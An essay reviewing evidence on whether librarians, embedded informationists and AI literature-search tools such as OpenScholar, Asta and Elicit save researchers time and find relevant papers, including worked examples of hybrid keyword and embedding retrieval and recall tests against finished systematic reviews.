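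It is harder to tell whether patients benefit. Perrier and colleagues found two studies in which patients went home sooner when their clinicians had requested a search. But Esparza, Shi and colleagues (2013) found that patients whose cases prompted a question for the librarian were sicker, stayed longer and cost more to treat. This is presumably because doctors ask more questions about difficult cases, so comparing these patients with others is unlikely to show the effect of the librarian's answer.

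No further randomised trial of a librarian answering service appears to have been done since 2020, and the newer studies rely mainly on users' reports. Vogel, Yaeger and Burnham (2024), in *Integrating Medical Librarians Into Infectious Disease Rounding Teams*, collected 28 surveys after rounds with a librarian. In 26, the doctor reported being more likely to seek information from the literature, but the study did not measure time. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, have since compared an AI tool with librarians on similar work.

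The largest recent claims of time saved come from *Enhancing patient care* (Martin, Grinstead and Linden, 2026), a survey of people for whom librarians at Providence, an American hospital group, had done searches. Everyone who replied said that the search had saved time, and 31% put the saving at more than seven hours. But only 23% of the surveys were returned, and there was no control group. One user wrote, "I never would have been able to replicate that on my own." Someone who would never have done the search without a librarian has not saved the hours it would have taken.

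Health Education England's *Value Proposition* (2020) estimates that health service libraries in England produce a net benefit of £77 million a year. The calculation multiplies the libraries' £54 million cost by 2.4, a ratio from an international review of other libraries. By this method, doubling the libraries' budget would double their estimated benefit, regardless of how the librarians used the money.

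### What would carry over to a research laboratory?

Perrier and colleagues found no studies of librarians giving direct services to researchers. Stovold cautions that the review included only studies that reported certain outcomes, so it may have left some out. Even so, we have to rely mainly on studies of doctors to judge whether an answering service would speed up research.

Some research questions do resemble the ones in Ottawa. The AI safety researcher with the test prompts wants to know whether anyone has already run the experiment. If somebody has, a librarian might find the paper in 14 minutes. But no single paper can show that nobody has, so the librarian would have to search much more widely before the researcher could be fairly confident that the experiment was new. The Ottawa service would probably have turned this question away because it could easily take more than 20 minutes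 to answer.

Librarians can also serve fewer people when questions take longer to answer. McGowan and colleagues estimated that their small team could answer 1,357 questions a month. If each question took a day, the team could answer about 40. Each answer would cost far more, but it might also save the researcher days rather than minutes. As in Ottawa, the time saved depends on whether the researcher would otherwise have done the search.

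The saving from cheaper staff may not carry over to AI safety research. In Ottawa, a physician's time cost three or four times as much per minute as a librarian's. A PhD student may earn less than a librarian, in which case the librarian has to be faster or better to be worth using. For a senior researcher at an AI company, the difference in pay could be larger than in Ottawa.

Researchers who hand over the reading may also miss the chance to learn how people in a field think about a problem, or to change their question after reading a few papers. They often need that understanding, while a doctor with a patient waiting needs an answer. A service like the one in intensive care, which supplied the papers with a synthesis and left people keen to read more, is probably a better model for research than one that sends a single citation to a BlackBerry.

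The Ottawa trial's design would work for researchers with little change, provided they agreed to have the answers to some of their questions withheld. The trial would need to count the questions they abandon, and to time the librarian and the researcher on the same questions.

A librarian who answers questions on request can also help only if people ask. The Ottawa clinicians sent only two or three questions a month, even with a device in their pocket. In Chicago, Brian and colleagues gave the hospital teams an online form for sending questions to the librarian, and nobody used it in ten weeks. The teams emailed five of the 203 questions that came up on rounds. They asked far more when the librarian was standing next to them, which is one argument for making a search specialist part of a research team.

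## What changes when a search specialist joins a research team?

Most of the evidence comes from systematic reviews. Anyone can look up the search methods in a published review and score them against a checklist, so it is easy to compare reviews done with and without a librarian. In several branches of medicine, the reviews done with a librarian score better. But these comparisons did not measure how long the reviews took.

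### Reviews with and without a librarian

Meert, Torabi and Costella (2016), in *Impact of librarians on reporting of the literature searching component*, scored reviews published in 20 leading paediatric journals between 2002 and 2011. A review got one point for each checklist item it reported, such as a search of the grey literature. The checklist had 15 items, but the researchers dropped one because the two markers disagreed about it too often, so the maximum score was 14. They also emailed the reviews' authors to ask whether a librarian had taken part, and analysed the 186 reviews whose authors replied.

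| | No librarian (105 reviews) | Librarian consulted (56) | Librarian on the team (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 14 | 6.61 | 7.25 | 8.40 |
| Average number of databases searched | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| Reported the full search strategy | 12% | 25% | 44% |
| Searched specialised or regional databases | 50% | 70% | 96% |
| Searched grey literature | 37% | 50% | 64% |
| Looked for later papers citing those found | 7% | 4% | 4% |

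Reviews with a librarian on the team scored 1.79 points higher on average than reviews without one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Teams that only consulted a librarian had a smaller advantage, which could be due to chance. Meert and colleagues cite a similar result from general internal medicine, where reviews with a librarian as coauthor did better on eight of 13 search standards.

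These scores measure what the authors reported, which may differ from what they did. A librarian who described a team's search properly without changing it would still raise the score. Among the 81 reviews with a librarian, the librarian drafted part of the manuscript in 14 and created the whole search strategy in only 28.

In *Effect of librarian collaboration on otolaryngology systematic review and meta-analysis quality*, Whitney, Shih and colleagues (2024) examined the searches in 505 reviews from ear, nose and throat journals, 88 of which mentioned a librarian's help. Three quarters of those 88 described at least one search well enough for someone else to repeat it, compared with just over half of the others. Two librarians rated the repeatable searches from 1 to 3. The median rating was 2.7 with a librarian's help and 2.2 without.

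The biggest difference was in the use of subject headings, which are standard labels that a database attaches to its papers. A search for the heading "tinnitus" can find papers that only mention ringing in the ears. The median rating for using headings was 3 with a librarian and 1 without, so the typical team without a librarian probably missed papers that better use of headings would have found. Both groups had a median of 3 for turning the research question into a search, and teams with a librarian were not significantly more likely to search grey literature or follow citations. The raters were librarians, and apparently knew for most of the reviews whether a librarian had helped.

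It is less clear that the librarian has to join the team. Whitney and colleagues found that searches with a librarian as coauthor scored only slightly higher than those where a librarian helped in another way (2.8 against 2.6), and the difference could be due to chance. But some librarians who were not named as authors may have done just as much work.

*Librarian involvement in systematic reviews was associated with higher quality* (Pawliuk, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied 191 reviews led by researchers at hospitals and other biomedical sites in Vancouver. For 118 of these, the authors said whether a librarian had been involved. Reviews with a librarian coauthor scored 15.4% higher for their reported search methods than reviews without any librarian. Of the authors who had not used a librarian, 27 (75%) had thought it unnecessary.

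### Did the librarians cause the difference?

A team that asks for a librarian may also be more careful in other ways or have more money. Whitney and colleagues found that reviews involving a librarian tended to appear in journals with higher impact factors, and they acknowledge that researchers with more resources may get a librarian's help more easily.

Librarians also choose their teams. At Queen's University in Canada, health librarians will advise anyone on a review, but they join a team only if the project looks sound. *Building capacity for librarian support and addressing collaboration challenges* (McKeown and Ross-White, 2019) lists what they consider before joining, including whether the team has a clear question and a protocol, and whether two people will screen every paper. The librarians became more selective partly because some teams had abandoned their reviews after a librarian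 had put a lot of time into them. Reviews that pass these checks would probably score above average even without a librarian's help.

A randomised trial avoids this problem, but the only one among these studies tested librarians as peer reviewers, not as team members. In 2023, *The BMJ* and two related journals randomised 400 manuscripts, mostly at *BMJ Open*. For half, the editors invited a librarian or information specialist as an additional peer reviewer. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews* (2025) reports that this made no significant difference to the searches in the revised manuscripts. The share with adequate reporting differed by 4.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval -2.0 to 10.7). The difference in risk of bias was 0.5 points, but the interval was wide, from about -14 to 15.

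However, the journals rejected 98 manuscripts in the group with the extra invitation and 70 in the control group. If the librarians helped editors spot the worst searches, the remaining manuscripts should have looked better than the control group's, which makes the lack of improvement more surprising. One likely reason is that peer reviewers arrive after the team has screened the papers and written up the results, when a new search could mean redoing much of that work. A librarian who joins at the start can change the search before anyone has relied on it. The trial therefore suggests that expert criticism alone is not enough, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from having a librarian join the team.

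A better search does not always change a review's conclusion, since a review could miss ten small studies and still reach the right answer. Careful searching still matters. *Searching for studies*, a guide for people who write Campbell Collaboration reviews, compares searching to data collection in an experiment, because an unrepresentative set of studies compromises everything that follows. No study appears to have measured how often a librarian's involvement changes a review's conclusions, or whether it makes the review finish sooner. To test the effect on conclusions, librarians could redo the searches for 50 finished reviews. The original teams would then add any missing studies to their analyses and count how many conclusions changed.

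### The hours a librarian puts in

Bullers, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *It takes longer than you think*, asked medical librarians how long they had spent on each part of their most recent systematic review. They analysed 105 responses.

| Task | Median hours | Average hours |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing the team | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Developing the search | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Adapting it to other databases | 3.0 | 5.4 |
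| Documenting the search | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Delivering the results | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Writing up the methods | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Teaching the team | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Without the teaching, the average total was 26.9 hours and the median 18.5. The averages are higher because a few reviews took far longer, including one for which the librarian spent 100 hours developing the search. Librarians with more years of experience did not search faster, and they tended to spend more time interviewing and teaching the team. The librarians estimated these times from memory, and some had only advised while others had done the whole search.

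Even 27 hours is a small part of a systematic review. Bullers and colleagues cite an older estimate that a meta-analysis takes 1,139 hours on average, including 588 hours for searching for papers, retrieving them and building a database of the results. To make up for the 27 hours, the librarian would have to save the rest of the team about 2.4% of that total. This seems achievable, since somebody else on the team would otherwise have to do the search.

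A thorough search may well improve a review, but it can also delay it by making more work for the rest of the team. Suppose the librarian searches several extra databases and finds 2,000 more papers to screen. At half a minute per abstract, two people who each screen all of them will spend a total of 33 hours, which is more time than the librarian spends.

Faster searching would not help much with this. Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of a new method for librarian-mediated literature searches for systematic reviews*, tested a method that uses small programs to convert a search from one database's format to another's. Searches using it took 8% as long as the control group's, making them 12.5 times as fast. Developing and adapting a search took an average of 13.8 hours in the survey by Bullers and colleagues. Cutting that to 8% would save nearly 13 hours, or about 1%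 of a 1,139-hour review.

For a library, the number of teams it can help is often the tighter limit. The librarians at Queen's joined 48 reviews in 2018. At 26.9 hours each, that would be about 1,290 hours, most of a full-time job. A consultation there takes between half an hour and two and a half hours, so a librarian could advise at least ten teams in the time it takes to join one. If advice brings at least a fifth of the benefit of joining, advising more teams would do more good overall. Advice might bring that much. In children's medicine, the score advantage for teams that consulted a librarian was about a third of that for teams that included one, but this estimate is too uncertain to settle the question.

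### Informationists on research projects

Unlike most research, systematic reviews use the literature as their data. Informationists have also joined laboratories and clinical studies, where reading is only part of the work. The US National Library of Medicine funded some of these placements by letting researchers who already had a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant apply for extra money to add an informationist to their projects. The library made eight two-year awards in 2012, 11 in 2014 and 11 in 2015.

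The awards were mainly meant to improve how teams handled their data. For example, informationists designed a database for a clinical trial and organised measurements of proteins. Many also searched the literature.

*Assessing the National Library of Medicine's Informationist Awards* (Deardorff, Florance and VanBiervliet, 2016) surveyed the lead investigators of the eight projects from 2012. Of the six who replied, two said the informationist had a large impact on their research and four said "some impact". Five said the informationist had helped them make progress towards the project's goals. On questions about particular kinds of work, four chose "large impact" for literature searching, more than chose it for any kind of data management.

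These encouraging answers came from very few people, and the investigators were replying to the organisation that had funded the help. One of the evaluators, Valerie Florance, had also helped to coin the word "informationist". All six investigators said they would add an informationist to future projects, though some set conditions, such as extra funding. None had yet added one to another project, although one informationist was still working with the original team. Half of the investigators had worked with their informationist only about once a quarter and the other half about once a month, too rarely for most people to consider the informationist part of the team.

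Deardorff and colleagues also held a 45-minute discussion with 13 of the informationists. Every award required the informationist to evaluate their own impact, but only one or two had carried out their evaluation plan or were on course to. The main obstacle was that nobody knew how the same project would have gone without them. Two years was also a short time to see results, and some projects stalled because equipment broke or data arrived late. One informationist's team disliked the evaluation and wanted her to concentrate on the research.

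The National Library of Medicine could have created a comparison group by choosing at random among suitable applicants. Even then, the effect would have been hard to detect, because research projects vary widely in length. If there had been 30 projects with an informationist and 30 without, and the standard deviation of project length had been a third of the average, the comparison would reliably detect a reduction in project time of about a quarter but would probably miss a reduction of 10%. The answering service in Ottawa was much easier to test because its librarians handled nearly 2,000 small questions.

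The NIH Library began placing informationists with research and clinical groups in 2001. Robison, Ryan and Cooper (2009), in *Inquiring Informationists*, interviewed six frequent users, five of whom said the informationist saved them time. The study was exploratory, and nobody measured the time saved. The interviewers were informationists at the same library, and they chose frequent users, who were presumably the most likely to have found the service worthwhile.

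The interviews are more useful for showing where the savings might come from. Some users valued the informationist's skill, while others seem mainly to have valued having someone to share the work, since one pointed out that a person can do only so many searches in a few days. As in Ottawa, that kind of help can save the scientist's time without reducing the total time spent searching.

### Being in the room

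An informationist with a desk near the group can learn what a written request leaves out. A request usually reaches a librarian as a sentence or two, written by someone who has already decided what to look for. At the NIH, informationists attended seminars, hospital rounds and journal clubs, so they could find out why a team wanted a paper and what it had already tried. One person interviewed by Robison and colleagues said it would be much less efficient to deal with somebody who did not know how the team worked. In the discussion about the awards, one informationist called attending the lab meeting "the best way to immediately take care of their information needs".

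A specialist who knows the team's plans can also search for terms the researchers don't know. Suppose the AI safety researcher with the test prompts asks a library for papers on "evaluation awareness". A librarian at a request desk would reasonably search for that phrase and its synonyms. A specialist who had heard the researcher describe the experiment might realise that psychologists have faced a similar problem for decades. They call clues that reveal an experiment's purpose to its participants "demand characteristics" and have developed ways to reduce them.

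A specialist on the team can also bring papers that nobody requested. Informationists at the NIH set up weekly alerts for new work and searched databases that the scientists did not normally use. One scientist said this helped the group's creativity "tremendously" by widening its view of where to look. This kind of help is the most likely to uncover a connection like Swanson's between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, though no such discovery came up in the interviews.

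Nobody appears to have compared an embedded specialist with a request desk for the same research teams. The best evidence that presence matters is from the Chicago hospital, where doctors asked more questions with a librarian beside them but ignored an online form. Robison and colleagues mention that new users at the NIH tended to start with routine requests and bring more complex projects later. If so, a trial of a few months would underestimate the benefit.

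Embedding a specialist in a research team has disadvantages too. One NIH researcher had almost stopped using the library's online resources: "I do less and less, I just ask [the informationist]." That is efficient until the informationist leaves, as some did partway through the National Library of Medicine's awards. A specialist also needs to understand the work. Some lead investigators on those awards would have preferred someone with more programming skill, and an AI safety team would probably feel the same. A specialist without that background would find it hard to tell whether two papers with different terminology describe the same experiment.

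Each specialist can also serve only a few teams. Some of the award-funded informationists were uneasy about spending so much time on one group when the rest of the university needed help. At the NIH, 14 informationists worked with more than 40 groups, or about three each. If each group had ten researchers and everyone earned the same, an informationist would cover their own salary by saving each researcher about 80 minutes in a 40-hour week, or by preventing four people a year from each spending three months on an experiment that somebody else had already done.

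## How do AI research assistants find, read and summarise papers?

An AI research assistant can work for thousands of people at once, whereas an informationist at the NIH worked with about three groups. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the free question-answering tool it describes received 30,200 questions in nine weeks. Each report took two and a half minutes on average to write and cost about 50 cents.

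Scholar QA comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, and builds on an earlier system called OpenScholar. Asai, He and colleagues released their code, models and paper store with *OpenScholar* (2024), so outsiders can follow a question through every step. Ai2 and others have since built newer systems, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), which announces the journal version of the OpenScholar paper, lists some of them. Many of the steps remain much the same.

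All these systems use retrieval-augmented generation. A language model working from memory can use only what it learned in training, and it often cannot tell where it learned it. OpenScholar first fetches passages from real papers and gives them to the model along with the question. Asai and colleagues write this as

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

where x is the question, D is the store of papers, R is the retriever that picks out passages, and G is the language model that writes the answer y with its citations C. If R misses a paper, G has no passage from it to cite, however good the model is at writing.

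Suppose the AI safety researcher asks, "Does removing signs of a test from the prompt change how often a language model misbehaves?"

### Rewriting the question

People tend to give AI research assistants long questions. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) reports that questions to Scholar QA average 37 words, compared with five for ordinary searches on Semantic Scholar, Ai2's academic search engine. Semantic Scholar's keyword search handles long questions badly, so OpenScholar has a language model turn the question into short searches, such as "evaluation awareness" or "sandbagging". Scholar QA's model also writes a version of the question for searching by meaning and picks out any limits on year, journal or field.

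If the model rewrites a question poorly, the search can miss relevant papers. The model might leave out the psychologists' term "demand characteristics", for example, or assign the question to the wrong field. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) put the same ten questions twice to Asta, Ai2's current assistant, which includes Scholar QA. For four of the ten, Asta assigned slightly different fields the second time.

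### Searching by words and by meaning

OpenScholar's store holds 45 million open-access papers. Asai and colleagues split each one into blocks of 250 words and added the paper's title to every block, which gave about 234 million passages. A search can then find one useful paragraph in a long paper. But splitting a paper can separate a result from its explanation. For example, a passage may include the phrase "this halved the rate" when "this" is explained only in the passage before it. Scholar QA reduces the problem by overlapping neighbouring passages by a sentence.

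One of the two main ways to search the passages is keyword search, which gives a higher score to passages that contain the query's words, especially rare ones. The standard formula is BM25. Keyword search is good at finding exact names, but it misses passages that express the same idea in other words.

Embedding search can find those passages. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that represents the meaning of a text. A neural network learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity then measures how close two lists are, by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them:

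cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers, and the researcher's question has the embedding (4, 3). Passage A reads "Models that recognise an evaluation follow safety rules more often" and has the embedding (3, 4). Passage B reads "Removing duplicate prompts from a language model test" and has the embedding (0, 5). Drawn as arrows, all three embeddings have a length of 5.

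- Passage A: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96
- Passage B: (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 15 / 25 = 0.60

Passage A comes first, as it should, even though B has more words in common with the question.

OpenScholar computes the embeddings of its passages in advance. For each question, it fetches the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It adds the ten most-cited papers from each Semantic Scholar keyword search and ten results from a web search of academic sites. Choosing papers by citations is a drawback for someone checking whether an experiment is new, because a paper from last month will have hardly any citations.

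Scholar QA combines the two kinds of search. It rescales the BM25 scores to run from 0 to 1, then adds 0.6 times the embedding similarity to 0.4 times the BM25 score. If passage A has a BM25 score of 0.2 and passage B has a score of 1, their totals are:

- Passage A: 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.66
- Passage B: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76

The irrelevant passage now ranks higher. Singh and colleagues chose these weights because they worked well on 500 artificial questions, but no fixed weights will suit every question.

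### Reranking and following citations

The next step, reranking, can correct this mistake. An embedding represents a passage without reference to any particular question, but a reranker processes the question and the passage together, so it is more likely to detect that passage B is about cleaning up data. Reranking all 234 million passages for every question would take far too long, so OpenScholar reranks only the hundred to a thousand or so that the search found. After reranking, Scholar QA keeps the best 50 passages.

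Asai and colleagues trained OpenScholar's reranker on data from a language model, which wrote questions based on abstracts and rated passages for relevance from 1 to 5. The reranker therefore learned from the language model's ratings, which may differ from a researcher's. Singh and colleagues compared another language model's relevance judgements with people's on a sample of 100 questions and found 80% agreement.

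OpenScholar also favours highly cited papers at this stage, and uses at most three passages from any one paper so that a single long paper doesn't crowd out the rest. Favouring highly cited papers could reinforce the focus on famous papers that Chu and Evans found in large fields.

Some tools also follow citations. Asta's paper finder, which *AstaBench* (2025) describes, uses a language model to sort the papers it finds by relevance. It then looks up papers that the most relevant ones cite, as well as papers that cite them, and judges those in the same way. This can find relevant papers that use terms the searcher doesn't know, but it would not have connected research on Raynaud's disease with research on fish oil.

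### Reading and drafting

OpenScholar gives the best passages directly to the model that writes the answer. In Scholar QA, a model first copies useful quotes from each paper's passages and abstract, and drops the paper if it finds nothing relevant. In both systems, the model reads excerpts rather than whole papers, so it could easily miss a warning on another page, for example that half the edited prompts still looked like tests.

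Text excerpts also leave out the figures. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the paper on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A figure shows that removing one component, which many people thought was the key to the system's success, made only a modest difference. The text doesn't mention this result, so an assistant that reads only text would miss it. PaperQA3 can also look at figures and tables.

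Scholar QA's model then writes an outline, assigns the quotes to its sections, and drafts the sections one by one. If no quotes fit a section, the model writes it from what it learned in training. Singh and colleagues first restricted the model to the quotes, but when the search found too little, the reports discussed the quotes without answering the question. According to Ai2's *Getting Started Guide* (2026), Asta now labels text without a source as "Model-Generated". Readers who miss the label may assume that this text is also based on papers.

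Even with good sources, a model can claim more than they show. Wiggers (2026), in *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta*, warns against "quietly broadening a study's conclusions". For example, a summary could turn an experiment on one language model into a claim about language models in general. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a trustworthy synthesis should separate what a study observed, how its authors interpreted it, and what the AI system concluded by itself. For the test prompts, the study might have observed that misbehaviour rose after the edits. The authors may attribute this to the model no longer recognising a test, but the edits could also have changed what the prompts asked for. A summary that reports only the authors' explanation would leave out this second possibility, which is a problem the researcher's own experiment needs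 to avoid.

### Citing, checking and revising

OpenScholar's model cites specific passages as it writes. These passages come from real papers, so fabricated citations are much less likely, but a cited passage may still fail to support the claim.

The model then revises its own answer:

1. It writes up to three sentences of feedback on the first draft.
2. If the feedback identifies a gap, the model writes a new query and fetches more passages.
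3. It revises the answer for each piece of feedback in turn.
4. It checks whether every claim that needs a citation has one, and adds any that are missing.

For the question about test prompts, the feedback might be, "The answer covers only edited prompts. Add studies that changed the model itself." The second search could then find work outside the scope of the first.

However, the same model writes, criticises and checks the answer, so if it misunderstood a passage the first time, it may well misunderstand it again. All the feedback concerns the first draft, so a mistake introduced during revision gets none. In the last step, the model looks for support after it has made the claim. The citation gives the reader somewhere to check, but the claim may have come from the model's memory.

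### Pipelines, agents and screening

OpenScholar and Scholar QA are fixed pipelines that take every question through roughly the same steps in the same order. This makes the time and cost predictable and lets developers test each step separately. But if a paper Scholar QA retrieves mentions a term such as "demand characteristics", the pipeline doesn't run a new search for it.

After each result, an agent's language model chooses whether to search again, open a document or write the answer. This is closer to how people alternate between searching and reading. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presents an open agent released on 1 December 2026. In training, the agent could use its tools up to 150 times per question, while some earlier open agents were limited to ten. White and colleagues also gave PaperQA3 more freedom than its predecessor to inspect documents and choose when to answer.

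That freedom makes an agent's mistakes harder to predict. An early mistake can affect every later search. Agents like DR Tulu 2 also learn from rewards for the quality of their answers. A good answer may need only 15 papers, so an agent could learn to stop long before it has found everything relevant. That would be a problem for someone checking whether an experiment is new.

Screening pipelines start from a list of records, which often comes from an ordinary database search. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which the user supplies the records and writes criteria for inclusion and exclusion. For a review of how models behave when tested, one criterion might be "compares a model's behaviour with and without signs of a test". A language model reads each title and abstract, decides whether the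 paper meets the criteria, and gives a reason. Each decision is independent of the others, so the system can make 120 at once and screen 10,000 records in about three and a half minutes.

A paper can fail this screening because its abstract leaves out the comparison the researcher cares about. Some systems allow for this uncertainty. *ReviewPilot* sorts records into five levels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", and rejects only the lowest two. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) had five agents with different instructions judge each clinical trial. If the agents disagreed, they had up to three rounds to reconsider, and a person could then settle any remaining disagreements.

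Screening also leaves a better record than the other designs. A researcher can look up why the system rejected a paper, correct the criterion and run the screening again. But the record can still give false confidence. ReviewPilot marks an extracted value as "verified" if the quote given for it appears in the paper, which doesn't guarantee that the quote supports the value.

### What current tools search

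By late 2026, several products combined these designs. Asta, for example, has both a paper finder and the report writer that grew out of Scholar QA. Ai2's *AstaBrief-8B* describes training one of Asta's report-writing models on pairs of reports on real users' questions. Two other language models had agreed on which report in each pair was better.

Elicit, a commercial research assistant, offers a search engine, reports and an agent. It also has a systematic review tool that automates screening and data extraction but only partly supports the search for papers. In September 2026 it added "Routines", which look for new evidence and update earlier work. PaperQA3 powers the literature agent of Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. The agent checks whether a paper has been retracted or comes from a predatory journal, one that charges authors to publish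 with little review.

The best-known chatbots have similar features. TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) lists a research mode for all four in October 2026. These modes search and read for several minutes, then write a report with citations. ReviewPilot's developers point out that such tools do not show which papers they rejected or why.

| Tool | What it searches | Main design |
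|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar | 45 million open-access papers, plus Semantic Scholar and academic websites | Fixed pipeline |
| Asta | 108 million abstracts and 12.4 million full texts | Fixed pipeline for reports, with a separate paper finder |
| Elicit | 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, plus uploaded documents | Agent and screening pipeline |
| Edison Literature | More than 150 million papers and patents | Agent |
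| ReviewPilot | PubMed, arXiv and OpenAlex | Screening pipeline |
| Chatbots' research modes | Mainly the web | Agent |

These totals are hard to compare because a tool may have only the abstract of a paper it counts. Asta has about one full text for every nine abstracts. If a group tried removing signs that a model was being tested but described the experiment only in an appendix, Asta could find it only if it had the paper's full text.

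Paywalls are one reason for the gap. OpenScholar uses the full text of open-access papers and only the abstracts of others. Li and colleagues obtained full texts through a licensing agreement with the publisher Elsevier. ReviewPilot tries several sources for each paper and lists those it can't retrieve, so researchers can add the missing files. Much AI safety research is free to read, but an old psychology paper on demand characteristics may not be. Indexes of academic papers often omit the forum posts and laboratory blogs where safety researchers also publish.

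An index can also be out of date. The newest version of OpenScholar's store that Asai and colleagues describe ends in October 2024, so it cannot contain an experiment from last year. OpenScholar could find that experiment only through Semantic Scholar or the web. Ai2 updates the index for Asta's reports every week.

### Stopping rules and repeated runs

Most fixed pipelines stop searching at a limit set by their developers, rather than when the same papers keep turning up. Scholar QA fetches at most 256 passages from full texts, and it fetched about 249 on average in the test by Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa. The limit therefore seems to have ended most of the searches, whether or not there was more to find.

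Users can sometimes change when a search stops. Asta's paper finder runs in a fast mode unless the user asks for an extensive set of papers, and Elicit can find up to 1,000. According to *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), the number of papers a general AI model finds depends on how long the user keeps exploring, and the search strategy stays largely hidden. The guide also warns that these searches tend to miss books and older work.

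Asking the same question again can also produce a different list of papers. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa repeated their ten questions, all about how to measure research, after four days. For one question, the second report cited 21 of the 22 papers in the first, but for another it cited only 13 of 38. The researchers did not check which report was better, and a short report can reasonably cite different papers from a large literature. But a researcher who asks only once cannot tell how much the list depends on chance.

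The variation probably has several causes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the rewritten query, the outline and the choice of quotes can change from one run to the next. In at least half of the first set of reports, Asta also cited more papers than its search had marked as relevant. Scholar QA's design probably explains this, because its model can read the abstracts of papers mentioned in a quote and then cite those papers.

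Screening a fixed list seems to give more consistent results than running a new search each time. Ren and colleagues ran their system repeatedly on the same set of about 2,200 clinical trials, so differences in search could not affect the result. Across the ten runs they compared, average agreement between decisions was above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

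Researchers can use the variation to estimate how much they have missed. For the question with 13 papers in common, the first report cited 38 papers and the second cited 29, of which 16 were new, making 54 in total. If both reports had drawn at random from the same pool, it would contain about 85 papers (38 × 29 / 13). But both runs favour the papers that are easiest to find, so the true number is probably higher. When two runs on the test prompts overlap this little, the researcher should keep searching before concluding that nobody has done the experiment.

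## How complete and accurate are their answers?

Researchers can test how much a tool misses by giving it the question from a finished systematic review and counting how many of the review's studies it finds. This is a better test than comparing two runs of the same tool, which gives only a rough idea of how much it misses.

### Rerunning finished reviews

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested Elicit against four reviews in February and March 2025. The reviews covered the harms of vaping, programmes to increase physical activity, drugs used in fertility treatment, and breast reconstruction. For each review's question, Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant, then screened them using criteria that Lau and Golder had adjusted to match the original review.

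| Average over four reviews | Elicit | Original reviewers' searches |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Precision | 41.8% | 7.6% |

Elicit seems to have found fewer papers, and there is no sign that its search was more precise. Its higher precision figure is the share of relevant papers among those it kept after screening, while the reviewers' figure is the share among all the papers they had to screen. The published counts imply that relevant papers made up about 5.8% of Elicit's lists before screening.

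The recall figure also combines losses from searching and screening. The original reviews included a total of 195 publications. Elicit's search missed 91 of these, and its screening rejected another 34. One rejected paper met every criterion but scored 4.8, and Elicit kept only papers that scored more than 4.8. Of the 91 papers the search missed, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit was searching, so most were missed because of the ranking and not the size of the index.

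Elicit kept 81 eligible studies, including 11 that the original teams had missed. The teams had found the other 70, which gives an estimate of 86% for human recall. The 94.5% in the table is higher because it was calculated as if Elicit and the reviewers together had found every eligible study. Even 86% may be too high, since both methods probably find the same easy papers.

Elicit has apparently improved a great deal since then. In *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a conference poster from November 2026, Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues report that its search found an average of 95.0% of the included studies across 888 Cochrane Library reviews. In Lau and Golder's test, the search alone found about 53%. Abstract screening kept 96.9% of the relevant papers, compared with 67% in the earlier test.

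Everyone who wrote the poster works for Elicit or the drug company Pfizer. The poster does not give the number of papers that the search returned. Finding 95% of the studies would be impressive in a list of 500 papers but much less so in a list of 40,000, the most that Elicit now allows. The poster also counts only studies with a resolvable DOI, the standard identifier for published papers, so it may leave out some of the more obscure ones.

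Another of the company's own tests suggests that users who read only the first page of results will miss many relevant papers. It used BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions with a known set of relevant papers for each. On average, Elicit found 39% of these papers in its first ten results and 71% in its first 200. The five other search systems did worse, and Google Scholar found 50% in its first 200.

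Elicit's screening may compare well with people's. The company reports that two human reviewers working together keep 98% of relevant abstracts and reject 69% of irrelevant ones, while Elicit keeps 97% and rejects 93%. If a search returned 10,000 papers, of which 100 were relevant, the human pair would keep 98 relevant papers and about 3,070 irrelevant ones. Elicit would keep 97 and about 690, missing one more relevant paper but leaving far fewer full texts to read. I would want an independent test of both on the same set of papers before relying on this comparison.

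General chatbots can also search for papers. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) gave five tools the same four questions about a treatment for heart failure. Three specialists then rated the papers without knowing which tool had found them. ChatGPT-5 with web search did best, with a median of 90% of its papers rated relevant.

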